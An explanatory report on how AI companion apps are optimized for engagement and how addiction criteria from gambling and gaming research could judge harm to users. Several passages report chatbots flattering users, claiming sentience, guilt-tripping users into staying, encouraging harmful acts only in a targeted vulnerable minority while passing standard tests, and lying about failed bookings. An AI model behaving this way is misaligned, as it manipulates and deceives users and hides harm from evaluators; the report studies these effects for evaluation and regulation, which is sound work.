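# Judging when AI companions' engagement optimization harms users: criteria from the behavioral addiction debates

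## What AI companions are and what behavioral addiction means

An AI companion is a chatbot built for, or regularly used for, friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. The term covers products such as Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters, and also general assistants such as ChatGPT when people turn to them for company. Many companies that run these systems practice engagement optimization, which means they train or tune a system to raise measures of use such as session length, messages sent or return visits. Such tuning could override a user's own choices and leave the user worse off. Psychologists and psychiatrists have argued for decades about when gambling, gaming, social media use or pornography use becomes an addiction, and their arguments are the obvious place to look for criteria for judging such harm.

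### Who uses AI companions

In the largest recent survey, the polling firm Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November that 33% of them had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Opinions of these companions varied widely by country. Almost half of the Australians who had one rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

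Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers could not tell whether lonely people seek out chatbots, chatbots change people's social lives, or something else explains both. Most companion users, however, had at least one strong in-person friendship. About 93% of the whole sample did, and even if all of the remaining 7% had an AI companion, more than three quarters of companion users would still have such a friendship.

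The share of US adults who use AI companions depends almost entirely on the definition. In a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 4% of adults said they used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from them, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), based on an Elon University survey three months later, classifies 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users".

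The Elon researchers' figure of 27% of adult internet users covers anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, one of which was amusement. Two thirds of them had used AI to entertain themselves, but only 20% had used it when feeling lonely and 9% for romantic chat. Twenty percent of 27% is a little over 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's 4%. The two surveys therefore give similar estimates of how many Americans look to a chatbot for company, and citing the 27% as a count of people in relationships with AI is a mistake.

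The Elon survey is more useful on which systems people use. Of its companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. These figures cover use for any purpose, but they suggest that a regulator who looked only at apps sold as companions would miss much of the companion use. Using general chatbots for companionship also makes that use harder to measure. Casale, Müller and Brand (2025), introducing a journal issue on disputes about behavioral addiction, point out that online services are merging, so knowing which platform a person uses may no longer identify a problem behavior. General chatbots are an extreme case, since an hour on ChatGPT may be spent on homework, confiding or romance.

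After using AI, 77% of the Elon respondents often or sometimes felt better and 16% often or sometimes felt worse. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% said they would not miss it at all. One in five had used an AI to assess whether their use of AI was healthy or dependent. 27% said that their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking, but this is weak evidence of engagement optimization, because a chatbot that ends its replies with a polite question would give the same impression even if its developer had not optimized it for engagement.

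### How addiction came to include behavior

A behavioral addiction is a lasting pattern of rewarding behavior that does not involve a drug and is marked by impaired control and significant harm. Impaired control means repeatedly failing to start, limit or stop the behavior as intended. The definition requires both impaired control and harm, so a person who chooses to play chess six hours a day and whose life is in good order is not addicted. Researchers also use a broader term, "problematic use", for use that causes difficulties, whether or not it qualifies as a disorder.

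Until fairly recently, psychiatrists considered only drugs and alcohol addictive. *The Classification of Substance Use Disorders* (Robinson and Adinoff, 2016) traces the change through the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook. The third edition, in 1980, listed "pathological gambling" as an impulse control disorder. The fifth edition (DSM-5), in 2013, moved gambling into the same chapter as alcohol and drugs, on the grounds that it engages the same reward systems in the brain and produces similar symptoms. People with a gambling disorder lose control of their gambling, crave it, escalate it, become irritable when they stop, and continue despite the damage.

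If addiction doesn't require a drug, any rewarding activity could be a candidate, so the DSM-5 is cautious. It lists internet gaming as a subject for further research and leaves out sex, exercise and shopping "addictions" because there was too little peer-reviewed evidence for diagnostic criteria. It also leaves the word "addiction" out of the official names of the drug diagnoses because the word's definition is uncertain.

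The World Health Organization went further in the eleventh revision of its *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD-11), which created a group called disorders due to addictive behaviors. *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11* (Stein, Szatmari et al., 2020) describes these as clinically significant syndromes, involving distress or dysfunction, that develop from repeated rewarding behavior other than drug use. The group names only gambling disorder and gaming disorder, but it also has a residual category for other behaviors that cause serious distress or impairment. This category can include pornography viewing and social media use, because the evidence does not yet justify a separate diagnosis for either. Compulsive sexual behavior has its own diagnosis, but it is classified as an impulse control disorder, as gambling used to be.

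The table shows the formal position in both systems. The DSM-5-TR, the 2022 text revision of the DSM-5, kept the earlier placements.

| Behavior | DSM-5-TR | ICD-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Diagnosis, in the chapter on addictive disorders | Diagnosis, as a disorder due to addictive behaviors |
| Gaming | Condition for further study (internet gaming only) | Diagnosis, as a disorder due to addictive behaviors |
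| Compulsive sexual behavior | No diagnosis | Diagnosis, as an impulse control disorder |
| Pornography use | No diagnosis | No diagnosis of its own; residual category |
| Social media use | No diagnosis | No diagnosis of its own; residual category |
| Chatbot use | No diagnosis | No diagnosis of its own; residual category at most |

The last row cannot be filled by analogy, because the answer depends on the comparison one picks. Role-play with a chatbot resembles gaming, erotic chat resembles pornography, and daily small talk resembles social media. However, Saunders (2025), in *Alcohol, Drugs and Addictive Behaviors in ICD-11*, describes one feature of the ICD-11 that could carry over to companions. Alongside gambling disorder and gaming disorder, the World Health Organization recognizes "hazardous gambling" and "hazardous gaming" as health risk factors, so a pattern of use can deserve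 attention before anyone is ill.

Specialists disagree about how far to extend the list of behavioral addictions. Casale and colleagues warn that researchers who go looking for addiction risk turning ordinary habits into illnesses, while those who refuse to look may miss a new condition that matters for public health. As a precedent for the first mistake, Robinson and Adinoff recall that the DSM once classed homosexuality as a mental disorder, a judgment that was based on social norms but looked like medicine at the time. Many people find it strange or sad to love a chatbot, and that reaction could lead to a diagnosis in the same way.

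### Why resemblance to gambling sets no threshold

One way to decide whether a new behavior should count as an addiction is to measure how closely it resembles a recognized one. Vansteene, Poupon and colleagues made the most thorough attempt so far in *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* (August 2026). They searched systematic reviews on gambling disorder and found 75 factors associated with it, in nine categories that include social environment, other psychiatric conditions, personality, cognition, genetics and brain measurements. They then compared six candidate conditions with gambling disorder, using alcohol use disorder as a benchmark, and checked whether the evidence on each factor pointed in the same direction. For example, if more men than women have a gambling disorder, they checked whether the same is true of gaming disorder.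 They left out factors with no data, calculated the share of matches within each category, and averaged those shares across the categories.

| Condition | Factors with any data | Agreement in direction with gambling disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol use disorder (benchmark) | 100% | 92.2% |
| Gaming disorder | 69.3% | 98.9% |
| Compulsive sexual behavior disorder | 48.0% | 89.7% |
| Binge eating disorder | 54.7% | 84.9% |
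| Compulsive buying–shopping disorder | 22.7% | 73.8% |
| Work addiction | 20.0% | 70.7% |
| Exercise addiction | 20.0% | 66.7% |

The agreement for gaming and compulsive sexual behavior is striking. No factor pointed the opposite way for either, and the remaining results were inconclusive. But the percentages cover only the factors researchers have studied, about 52 of the 75 for gaming and 36 for compulsive sexual behavior. The evidence also varies in quality. When Vansteene and colleagues weighted each factor by the strength of the research behind it, gaming scored 85.2% and compulsive sexual behavior 50.1%. Work addiction scored 84.5%, almost the same as gaming, although only a fifth of its factors had data.

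These results support treating gaming disorder as related to gambling disorder, but a clinician can't use them to judge how much gaming is too much. Most of the 75 factors are correlates, such as sex, temperament or a second diagnosis, and two groups of people can share them all while only one group copes. In the benchmark row, gaming disorder agrees with gambling disorder more closely than alcohol use disorder does, but it would be absurd to infer that gaming is a more certain or more serious addiction than alcoholism.

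A threshold for harm has to come from measured damage, which Vansteene and colleagues could not include because there were too few studies on functional impairment (significant damage to work, study, health, relationships or another important part of life), the need for care, or response to treatment. They say they set out to assess similarity, not to propose diagnostic criteria. They also cite a five-year study in which excessive involvement in such behaviors was often transient, and a pooled analysis of 94 studies from the pandemic years with prevalence estimates of 9.4% for sex addiction and 21% for food addiction. Rates that high are probably due in large part to low cut-offs on questionnaires.

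AI companions have no resemblance score. Vansteene and colleagues left out social media addiction and internet addiction because both are broad umbrella terms, and a general chatbot covers at least as many activities. Their list of factors, drawn from gambling, might also miss what matters most about companions. They concede that it may omit features specific to other conditions, such as body-image goals in exercise addiction. For companions, the likely omission is attachment, because users may grieve the loss of a companion in a way that gamblers don't grieve the loss of a slot machine.

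### Diagnosing a person and judging a product

People who call an app addictive often conflate whether a user has a disorder with whether the company wrongs its users through its product. A clinician makes the first judgment about an individual, using evidence about the person's control and functioning, in order to decide on care. Vansteene and colleagues note that a diagnosis opens the way to treatment, which only about 10% of people with gambling disorder ever receive, but also brings stigma. The second judgment depends on what the company built, what it knew and what it could have done instead. Courts now face a version of this question in lawsuits over social media, and the American Psychological Association's *Judicial notebook* (2026) discusses whether they can hold companies responsible for mental health harms associated with their platforms.

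Whether a user has a disorder and whether the developer has done something wrong are separate judgments. Suppose Daniel spends nine hours a day on role-play with a general-purpose chatbot. Its developer has never tuned it for engagement, and it suggests breaks. Daniel has tried many times to stop, has failed, and has lost a job over it. He may well have a disorder, and the developer may have done nothing wrong. Maria uses a different app for half an hour each evening. Its developer found that users stay longer if the character sounds hurt when they say goodbye, and released that version. Most nights Maria stays ten minutes longer than she meant to and is mildly annoyed about it. No clinician would diagnose her with a disorder, but the developer has tricked her into staying.

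Regulators who count only diagnosable cases will miss Maria, and there may be a million users like her. A high rate of disorder among an app's users also doesn't show that the developer caused it, because people who are already struggling may be more likely to sign up. Gallup's finding on loneliness could have the same explanation.

The addiction criteria can still help evaluate the product if researchers apply them to groups of users and to changes in design. For example, if a company introduced goodbyes in which the companion acts hurt, and failed attempts to cut down then became more common only among users who saw them, that would be evidence that these goodbyes make it harder to cut down.

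An evaluator who has to reach both judgments should begin with what the company optimizes, since that shows which behaviors to look for. The next questions are whether users have lost control or merely use the product a lot, and then whether they suffer lasting harm that loneliness, depression or some other cause does not explain. At this stage the evaluator should also carefully weigh users' own statements that they are addicted, because people may say this out of shame as well as compulsion. The evaluator then asks what users would choose for themselves on reflection, and whether they want the companion more than they enjoy it. Maria's case depends on these questions, and an evaluator looking only for illness would miss it. The last question about the effects is whether the design caused them. Answering it takes the most demanding evidence, and there is little point in gathering that evidence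 until there is an effect to explain. Only then does the evaluator use the law and the company's own standards to determine what anyone must do about it.

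## Finding out what a companion is optimized for

A company can optimize a chatbot for engagement at several points. It chooses which measures of use to track. It can train a second model to predict those measures, then use the predictions to pick replies or retrain the chatbot. Before each release, it can test new versions on users and keep whichever one they use most. An evaluator needs to check all of these, because a company that never trains on session length may still release the version with the longest sessions.

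### From a measure of use to a reply

Chai Research, which runs an app where people chat with characters designed as friends, mentors or fictional figures, published an early and unusually open account of how it optimized its chatbots for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) starts with four measures. Mean conversation length is the average number of messages a user sends per session. Retry rate is the share of replies that users ask the chatbot to regenerate. Star rating is the share of ratings that reach a chosen number of stars. Retention is the share of new users who come back on a given day, usually the thirtieth.

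Companies usually care most about retention, but it takes a month to observe and doesn't show which replies affected it. Chai therefore trained a reward model, a second and much smaller model that scores individual replies. It took the labels for the training examples from users' behavior instead of paying people to write them. In the main version, a reply counts as engaging if the user sends at least a set number of messages after it. If that number is two and a conversation ends after the chatbot's tenth reply, the first eight replies count as engaging and the last two do not. The label doesn't account for why the user stopped, so if she left because the chatbot had calmed her enough to sleep, the reply that calmed her counts as not engaging.

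Chai's chatbot drafted four replies to every message, and the app showed the user only the one that the company's reward model scored highest. This method, called best-of-N sampling, leaves the chatbot unchanged, so an auditor who inspected only the chatbot would miss it. Other companies use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely.

Companies then compare versions in A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old version or a new one and measure the difference in behavior. Choosing the winner is a form of optimization too. If a team builds ten versions and always releases the one with the highest return rate, the chatbot will drift toward whatever brings people back, even if nobody trained it to do that.

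### Longer conversations and returning users at Chai

In Chai's most informative experiment, which ran for thirty days, Irvine and colleagues gave separate groups of new users the same chatbot with one of three reward models or with none.

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
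| not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a 30% improvement would turn a retention rate of 10% into 13%. Predicting whether users would keep chatting lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least. Predicting retries barely lengthened conversations but improved retention about twice as much. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, and this was a single experiment, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Still, "engagement" covers at least conversation length and retention, which a company can raise separately, so an evaluator should ask which one it chose.

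Because Chai assigned users at random, the reward models very probably caused these changes. It is unclear whether the changes benefited users. Irvine and colleagues assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk longer and come back, but they did not test whether users were glad to have spent the extra time. Users rated some replies, but 84% of the ratings were the top mark, which leaves little room to detect an improvement. The paper also reads like a draft, with an "X" in place of some results.

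A reward model trained on continuation will give high scores to whatever tends to precede long conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) offers possible examples from the chat logs of a group that included extremely heavy users. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to last more than twice as long. Conversations also tended to run longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and people who are already absorbed may draw out more such messages. But a reward model learns from correlations, so it could give a high score to a declaration of love even if such declarations don't cause people to keep talking.

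### Meta's characters

In March 2026 Meta published *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a detailed account of how it builds the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal is to improve the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is the average share of a test's periods in which a user engages. If the periods are days, someone who chats on three days out of seven scores 3/7. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. After the public launch in July 2024, the company tested eight new versions for seven days each. Seven of them raised both measures, by as much as 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

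Most of the training signal came from a reward model rather than from session length. Annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one, and the reward model was trained on their choices. The researchers also trained models to predict what users would do, such as whether they would write again within ten minutes. They used two of these predictions to select training examples but kept them out of reinforcement learning, because a chatbot can exploit the flaws in such signals. For example, users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, so a model trained on those ratings learns to flatter. A company that worked this way could truthfully deny training on session length, even though its annotators choose the more engaging replies and it judges each new version by how much people use it.

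The twelfth version failed. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, but in the A/B test depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. The chatbot had learned to write replies that scored well but did not hold people's interest. Meta now tries to keep that win rate below 65%.

This safeguard protects engagement rather than users. A version that kept people longer by making them feel guilty about leaving could pass, because they really would stay longer. Nie and colleagues also describe safety checks and track traits such as preachiness, emoji use and unnecessary refusals, but none of the measures they list would show whether people were better off. Even so, outsiders know more about Meta's methods than about those of Character.AI or Replika, which Nie and colleagues call opaque.

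### Training on users' ratings

A thumbs-up is not necessarily a safer target than session length, even though users give it deliberately. OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

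OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the weight of each signal affects the result. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This and other changes had each looked beneficial individually, but in the company's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

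Testing before the release did not catch the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process and decided to trust the positive results. It completed the rollout on April 25 and began to reverse it on April 28. The company later promised to block launches over concerns about behavior even when A/B tests look good.

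Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that the version stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that the version was too eager to keep the conversation going. That August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) stated that the company cares less about time spent than about whether users do what they came for, and that it also tracks whether they return. In October, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, a memo to employees set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The memo is consistent with the statement because daily use and time spent are different measures, but both measure engagement.

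Training on ratings doesn't always make conversations longer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot to earn "love" reactions from its users, with at least a million prompts for each version. Giving more weight to predicted reactions earned the chatbot more of them, but the most heavily optimized version began to end conversations unnecessarily. This is probably because people react warmly to a goodbye, much as Meta's users gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat. An evaluator who looked only for messages that delay leaving would miss this distortion.

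Averages can also hide much worse behavior toward a few users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model. In each round, the model answered simulated users, another model rated the answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down as those users, and the researchers retrained the first model on the ratings. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave a thumbs-up for encouragement. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging them.

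The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users reward such encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from cues in their background and encouraged harmful behavior only in them, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. It scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harm. Filtering out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In another setting, a chatbot had learned to lie about failed bookings, and filtering led it to talk users out of booking instead.

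The experiments used simulated users whose vulnerability was built in by the researchers, so we can't tell from the results how often this happens in real products. But they show that a companion can get good average ratings while seriously harming a small group of users, and in an app with a million users, even 2% is 20,000 people.

### A user with two sets of preferences

A company can make its users worse off by giving them more of whatever they use, even if it doesn't want to exploit anyone. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how with a mathematical model. The model describes someone scrolling through a feed, but it can also apply to a chatbot, with replies in place of posts. The user has impulses, which respond to each reply as it comes, and considered preferences, which weigh the session against other ways to spend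 the time. The model treats the considered preferences as what the user actually wants.

Take Maria, who stays longer each evening than she means to. Four quantities describe her sessions:

- *v* is the average value of a reply to her, by her considered preferences, while she still wants more.
- *W* is the value of what she would otherwise do in the time one reply takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each reply, that she still wants to continue on reflection.
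- *p* is the probability that a reply triggers an impulse to continue, so that she carries on without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", after food that is hard to stop eating.

Her session has two phases. In the first she wants to be there. It lasts 1/(1 − *q*) replies on average, and each brings her a net gain of *v* − *W*. In the second she has had enough, but she stays until a reply fails to trigger the impulse. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) replies on average, and each costs her *W*. Adding the phases gives:

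Average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Average net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net benefit would be negative, Maria doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero. Now let *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, and suppose the developer makes the replies increasingly moreish without making them better.

| *p* | Average session length | Average net benefit |
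|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 replies | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 replies | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 replies | 1 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

Between the first row and the third, Maria's sessions get 80% longer while her benefit falls by 80%. The developer sees only the session lengths, so would record steady progress until she abruptly quit.

If the developer instead keeps *p* at zero and makes the replies worthwhile for longer, so that *q* rises to 8/9, Maria's sessions again grow to nine replies, but her benefit rises to 9. Someone who sees only session length cannot tell this improvement from the earlier change, which left her with a benefit of 1.

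This simple model treats replies as independent of each other, although a companion's replies build on what came before. It also assumes that Maria can accurately predict what a session will be worth to her. It leaves out how past use of an addictive product changes later enjoyment, so a high *p* is not the same as addiction. The result depends heavily on *W*, so the same design can serve one user well and another poorly. For an isolated person with little else to do, say with *W* = 0.2, the nine-reply session in the table's third row is worth 8.2 instead of 1.

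### When engagement tracks value

Developers can reasonably answer that people usually come back to things because they like them. Irvine and colleagues got their best retention partly by avoiding replies that users rejected, which sounds like ordinary quality control. Meta's characters also violated the instructions that defined them less often before launch, with the rate falling from 26.6% to 7.5%. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer sessions mean happier users if *p* is zero and the content improves.

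Often, though, the same feature makes replies both better and harder to leave. Humor and warmth probably work this way. Suppose that *v* is 2 + 2*p*, with *W* and *q* as before. As *p* rises, Maria's benefit climbs from 5 to about 9.7 while her average session grows from five replies to about seven. As *p* rises further, her sessions grow to about nineteen replies, but her benefit falls to zero. Longer sessions therefore indicate greater benefit only up to about seven replies, and session lengths alone don't show where that changes.

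To find it, a company has to measure something else. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveys that compare satisfaction with session length. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then declines, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. Asking the next day would be better than asking right after a session, when the impulse may still affect the answer. The company can also ask people how long they meant to stay. In the table's third row, Maria wants five replies and gets nine, and a gap of four corresponds to a *p* of 0.8. However, a company shouldn't simply minimize this gap, because people who never open the app have no regrets about it.

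Long-run retention is a weaker test than it seems. In the third row, Maria has lost four fifths of her benefit but still comes back because some remains. The people who leave are those with better alternatives. With *p* at zero, anyone with *W* below 2 would come, but with *p* at 0.8, anyone with *W* above about 1.1 stops coming. A company should count how many people quit as well as how long the others stay. If it looks only at the remaining users, it will see long sessions among the people with the worst alternatives. Week-long tests are even less informative, partly because early appeal may fade.

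When a user has a clear aim, a company can measure whether the task was completed to learn whether the app was useful, rather than just how much it was used. The company needs to check this outside the conversation, because the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained earned good ratings by lying about bookings. Companionship rarely has a clear endpoint, but a user can still set one. For example, a user might want to rehearse a difficult phone call, and the app could ask the next day whether the call took place.

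Companies can also interrupt the impulse directly by having the app suggest a break. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that if many users then leave at once, that is evidence of high moreishness, since people who still wanted to talk would have carried on.

### What to request from the company

Regulators have already written many of the questions needed to find out what a companion is optimized for. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to provide information about their AI companions. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) demands plans for making chat sessions longer or more frequent, and any connection the company has drawn between use and revenue. It also demands monthly figures for minutes of use at the median and at the 75th and 95th percentiles. The percentiles matter because an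 average can hide how much time the heaviest users spend.

An evaluator should ask the company exactly which event each reward predicts and within what time, how much weight the reward has, and whether the prediction is used to select training examples, drive reinforcement learning or pick replies. The evaluator should also ask for the instructions given to annotators, because at Meta the word "engaging" entered training through those instructions.

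The company should also hand over its criteria for releasing a version, preferably as written before the test. The FTC's order covers some of this, including the metrics and thresholds a company used and the job titles of the people who approved the release. The request should also include objections from staff. In OpenAI's case, the April update did well on the written metrics, and the warning came from testers who couldn't quantify their concern.

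Finally, the evaluator needs the logs of all A/B tests, including tests of versions the company rejected. The logs should give each test's length, every measure recorded, and separate results for the heaviest users and for any group likely to be vulnerable. If one version left users more satisfied but shortened their sessions, and the company rejected it for that reason, then the company was optimizing for session length, whatever it says publicly.

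## Separating heavy use from loss of control

An evaluator can learn from a company's logs that someone chats with a companion four hours a day, but not whether she could stop if she wanted to. Researchers have studied the difference between heavy use and loss of control most closely in gaming, where millions of people play for long hours and a small minority come to harm. The two official definitions of disordered gaming differ on which signs count, and many scales for chatbot addiction resemble the looser one.

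### Two definitions of disordered gaming

The DSM-5 lists nine criteria for internet gaming disorder, and a person who meets any five within a year qualifies. The ICD-11 requires all three of its criteria for gaming disorder, together with marked distress or significant impairment in an important part of life. The pattern normally has to last 12 months, though clinicians can diagnose severe cases sooner. The table compares the two lists, which *Predictive power of the DSM-5 criteria for internet use disorder* (Bottel, Brand and colleagues, 2023) gives in full.

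| DSM-5 criterion (any five) | Nearest ICD-11 requirement (all needed) |
|---|---|
| Preoccupation with games | None |
| Withdrawal symptoms on losing access to games | None |
| Tolerance: needing to spend more and more time on games | None |
| Loss of control: unsuccessful attempts to control gaming | Impaired control over gaming |
| Loss of interest in earlier hobbies | Gaming takes increasing priority over other interests and daily activities |
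| Continuing despite knowing of psychosocial problems | Continuing or escalating despite negative consequences |
| Deceiving family, therapists or others about the amount of gaming | None |
| Escape: gaming to relieve a bad mood | None |
| Jeopardizing or losing a relationship, job or opportunity | Marked distress or significant impairment |

Five of the DSM-5 criteria, enough to qualify, have no counterpart in the ICD-11. Suppose Ana writes a fantasy saga with a chatbot for four hours every evening. She plans the next chapter on the bus and wishes she had more time for it. Writing cheers her up after a bad day, and she gets irritable when the service is down. She tells her brother that she spends less time on it than she does, because he would laugh at her. If we replace "game" with "chatbot" in the criteria, Ana meets those for preoccupation, tolerance, escape, withdrawal and deception.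 But she has never tried to cut down, she does her job well and she sees her friends. The DSM-5 does mention clinically significant impairment or distress, but it treats meeting five criteria as the indication of that. A questionnaire that counts criteria will therefore flag Ana, even though she meets none of the ICD-11 requirements.

The choice of definition also changes the results in real samples. Bottel and colleagues cite a study of high-risk Korean adolescents in which 32.4% met the DSM-5 criteria and 6.4% met those of the ICD-11. *Measuring Internet Gaming Disorder and Gaming Disorder* (Karhulahti, Martončik and Adamkovič, 2021) describes interviews with 100 people who had sought treatment for gaming problems. The DSM-5 wording produced 61 positive results and the ICD-11 wording 36. The lower figure isn't necessarily better, because some of the people whom the ICD-11 wording missed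 may have needed the help they sought.

### Why the ICD-11 leaves out four familiar signs

Tolerance makes most sense for drugs. A heavy drinker needs more alcohol to feel the same effect because the body has adapted, but a gamer may want more time because the game has become more interesting or friends have joined. Withdrawal has a similar problem. Karhulahti and colleagues point out that the DSM-5 ties it to someone taking the game away, and a teenager whose parents confiscate her guitar may be irritable and sad too.

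Deception depends heavily on who is around to deceive. A boy with strict parents may lie about a single hour of play, while a man who lives alone has nobody to lie to. Companion users have an extra reason to hide their use, since others may look down on it. As for escapism, relaxing after a bad day is an ordinary reason to play a game or talk to a friend.

Musetti, Floros and colleagues (2025) report in *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* that deception and escapism are common among highly engaged gamers who are not addicted, so these signs do little to identify those who are. They add that impaired control may partly cover tolerance and withdrawal. Someone who keeps returning to a game because stopping feels unbearable would still be identified by their failed attempts to stop. They acknowledge that the stricter definition can miss people with real problems.

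Experts on gaming disorder largely agree with these omissions. Castro-Calvo and colleagues asked 29 of them to rate each criterion in a Delphi study, which surveys a panel repeatedly to see where its members agree. The panel concluded that tolerance and escapism cannot distinguish problematic gaming from harmless gaming. It rated the ICD-11 criteria highly, except that it did not agree that losing interest in other activities was a valid sign. Musetti and colleagues report this exception, which Bottel and colleagues leave out of their summary, and suggest that it arose because such interests vary so much in the general population. A Delphi study measures agreement rather than accuracy, but the experts' reasoning here is easy to check against ordinary life, since people often drop old hobbies when they find a new one.

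Neither manual sets a number of hours for diagnosis. Under the ICD-11, frequent gaming is not enough for a diagnosis without the other features, and the consequences for a person's life matter far more than the time spent. One reason is that one person can lose a job over the same number of hours that does another no harm. Hours of play also leave out time spent thinking about the game, reading about it or discussing it. Musetti and colleagues describe a study in which Adamkovič and colleagues mapped how symptoms go together in 2,846 young adult gamers and 746 esports players. Loss of control and continuing to play despite problems were central in most of the maps, and the pattern did not differ significantly with the amount of time people played.

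An evaluator can still use hours to decide whom to question first, but hours are a poor guide to what the questioning will find. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) summarizes the case of a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all modeled on an idol he admired. He spent about two hours a day with them, half as much time as Ana, but his sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two sisterly characters, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. His distress and impairment seem clear, but loss of control is less clear because he changed his habits fairly quickly once he had a plan.

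### The dispute over the WHO's decision

The World Health Organization (WHO) prepared its decision on gaming disorder at annual meetings, which began in 2014 and involved 66 experts from 25 countries. According to Musetti and colleagues, most psychiatrists and clinically minded psychologists supported the new diagnosis, while its opponents came mainly from media psychology.

In 2017 Aarseth and colleagues published an open letter asking the WHO to withdraw its gaming disorder proposal. They accepted that some people have serious problems with gaming but doubted that these amounted to a new disorder. They argued that the research was of low quality, that researchers disagreed about the symptoms and how to measure them, and that the criteria relied too heavily on those for drugs and gambling. They also expected the diagnosis to do harm. A moral panic about games would lead doctors to treat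 healthy children, the diagnosis would stigmatize millions of ordinary players, and researchers would try to confirm the disorder instead of investigating where normal play ends.

Saunders and colleagues defended the proposal that year, arguing that clinics were already opening in response to worried players and families, and that many cases remained hidden. They also wrote that gaming disorder shared many features with gambling disorder and drug addictions, including activity in similar areas of the brain, and that health services needed a definition before they could organize prevention and treatment.

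Van Rooij and colleagues, several of whom had signed the open letter, answered such defenses in 2018 by urging the WHO to postpone the diagnosis out of caution. They argued that a diagnosis needs much stronger evidence than a research topic does, because people can abuse it. They asked for studies with publicly registered plans and for a reason to single out gaming from other absorbing activities. They also wanted clinicians to explore treating depression or social anxiety first, in case the gaming was only a symptom. Rumpf and colleagues replied that the critics overlooked clinical and public health needs, which the ICD exists to serve. They also warned that the games industry had an interest in denying the problem and could use the critics' arguments to do so.

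After the World Health Assembly approved the gaming disorder diagnosis in May 2019, the Entertainment Software Association, a trade body, insisted that video games are not addictive. Whatever the industry's motives, critics of the diagnosis were right to question its criteria. Musetti and colleagues cite a review by Floros and Mylona, which found that the ICD-11 uses essentially identical criteria for gambling and gaming, with no clear justification for carrying them over.

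The fear of mass diagnosis is less convincing as an objection to the ICD-11's wording, because a child who plays for hours but sleeps well and keeps up at school does not meet the requirement of distress or impairment. This requirement protects children only if the people who screen them apply it. Karhulahti and colleagues examined 17 questionnaires that claim to measure one of the two official definitions, and all but one left out part of the criteria. Some replaced the risk of losing a job or a relationship with merely having a "problem" in that area. A loose questionnaire is therefore more likely than the definition behind it to label healthy players as disordered.

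The critics' concern about the stigma of a diagnosis matters less when a regulator compares two versions of an AI companion app, because the regulator diagnoses nobody. Their objection to borrowed criteria applies in full to most chatbot addiction scales, because researchers built them from such criteria.

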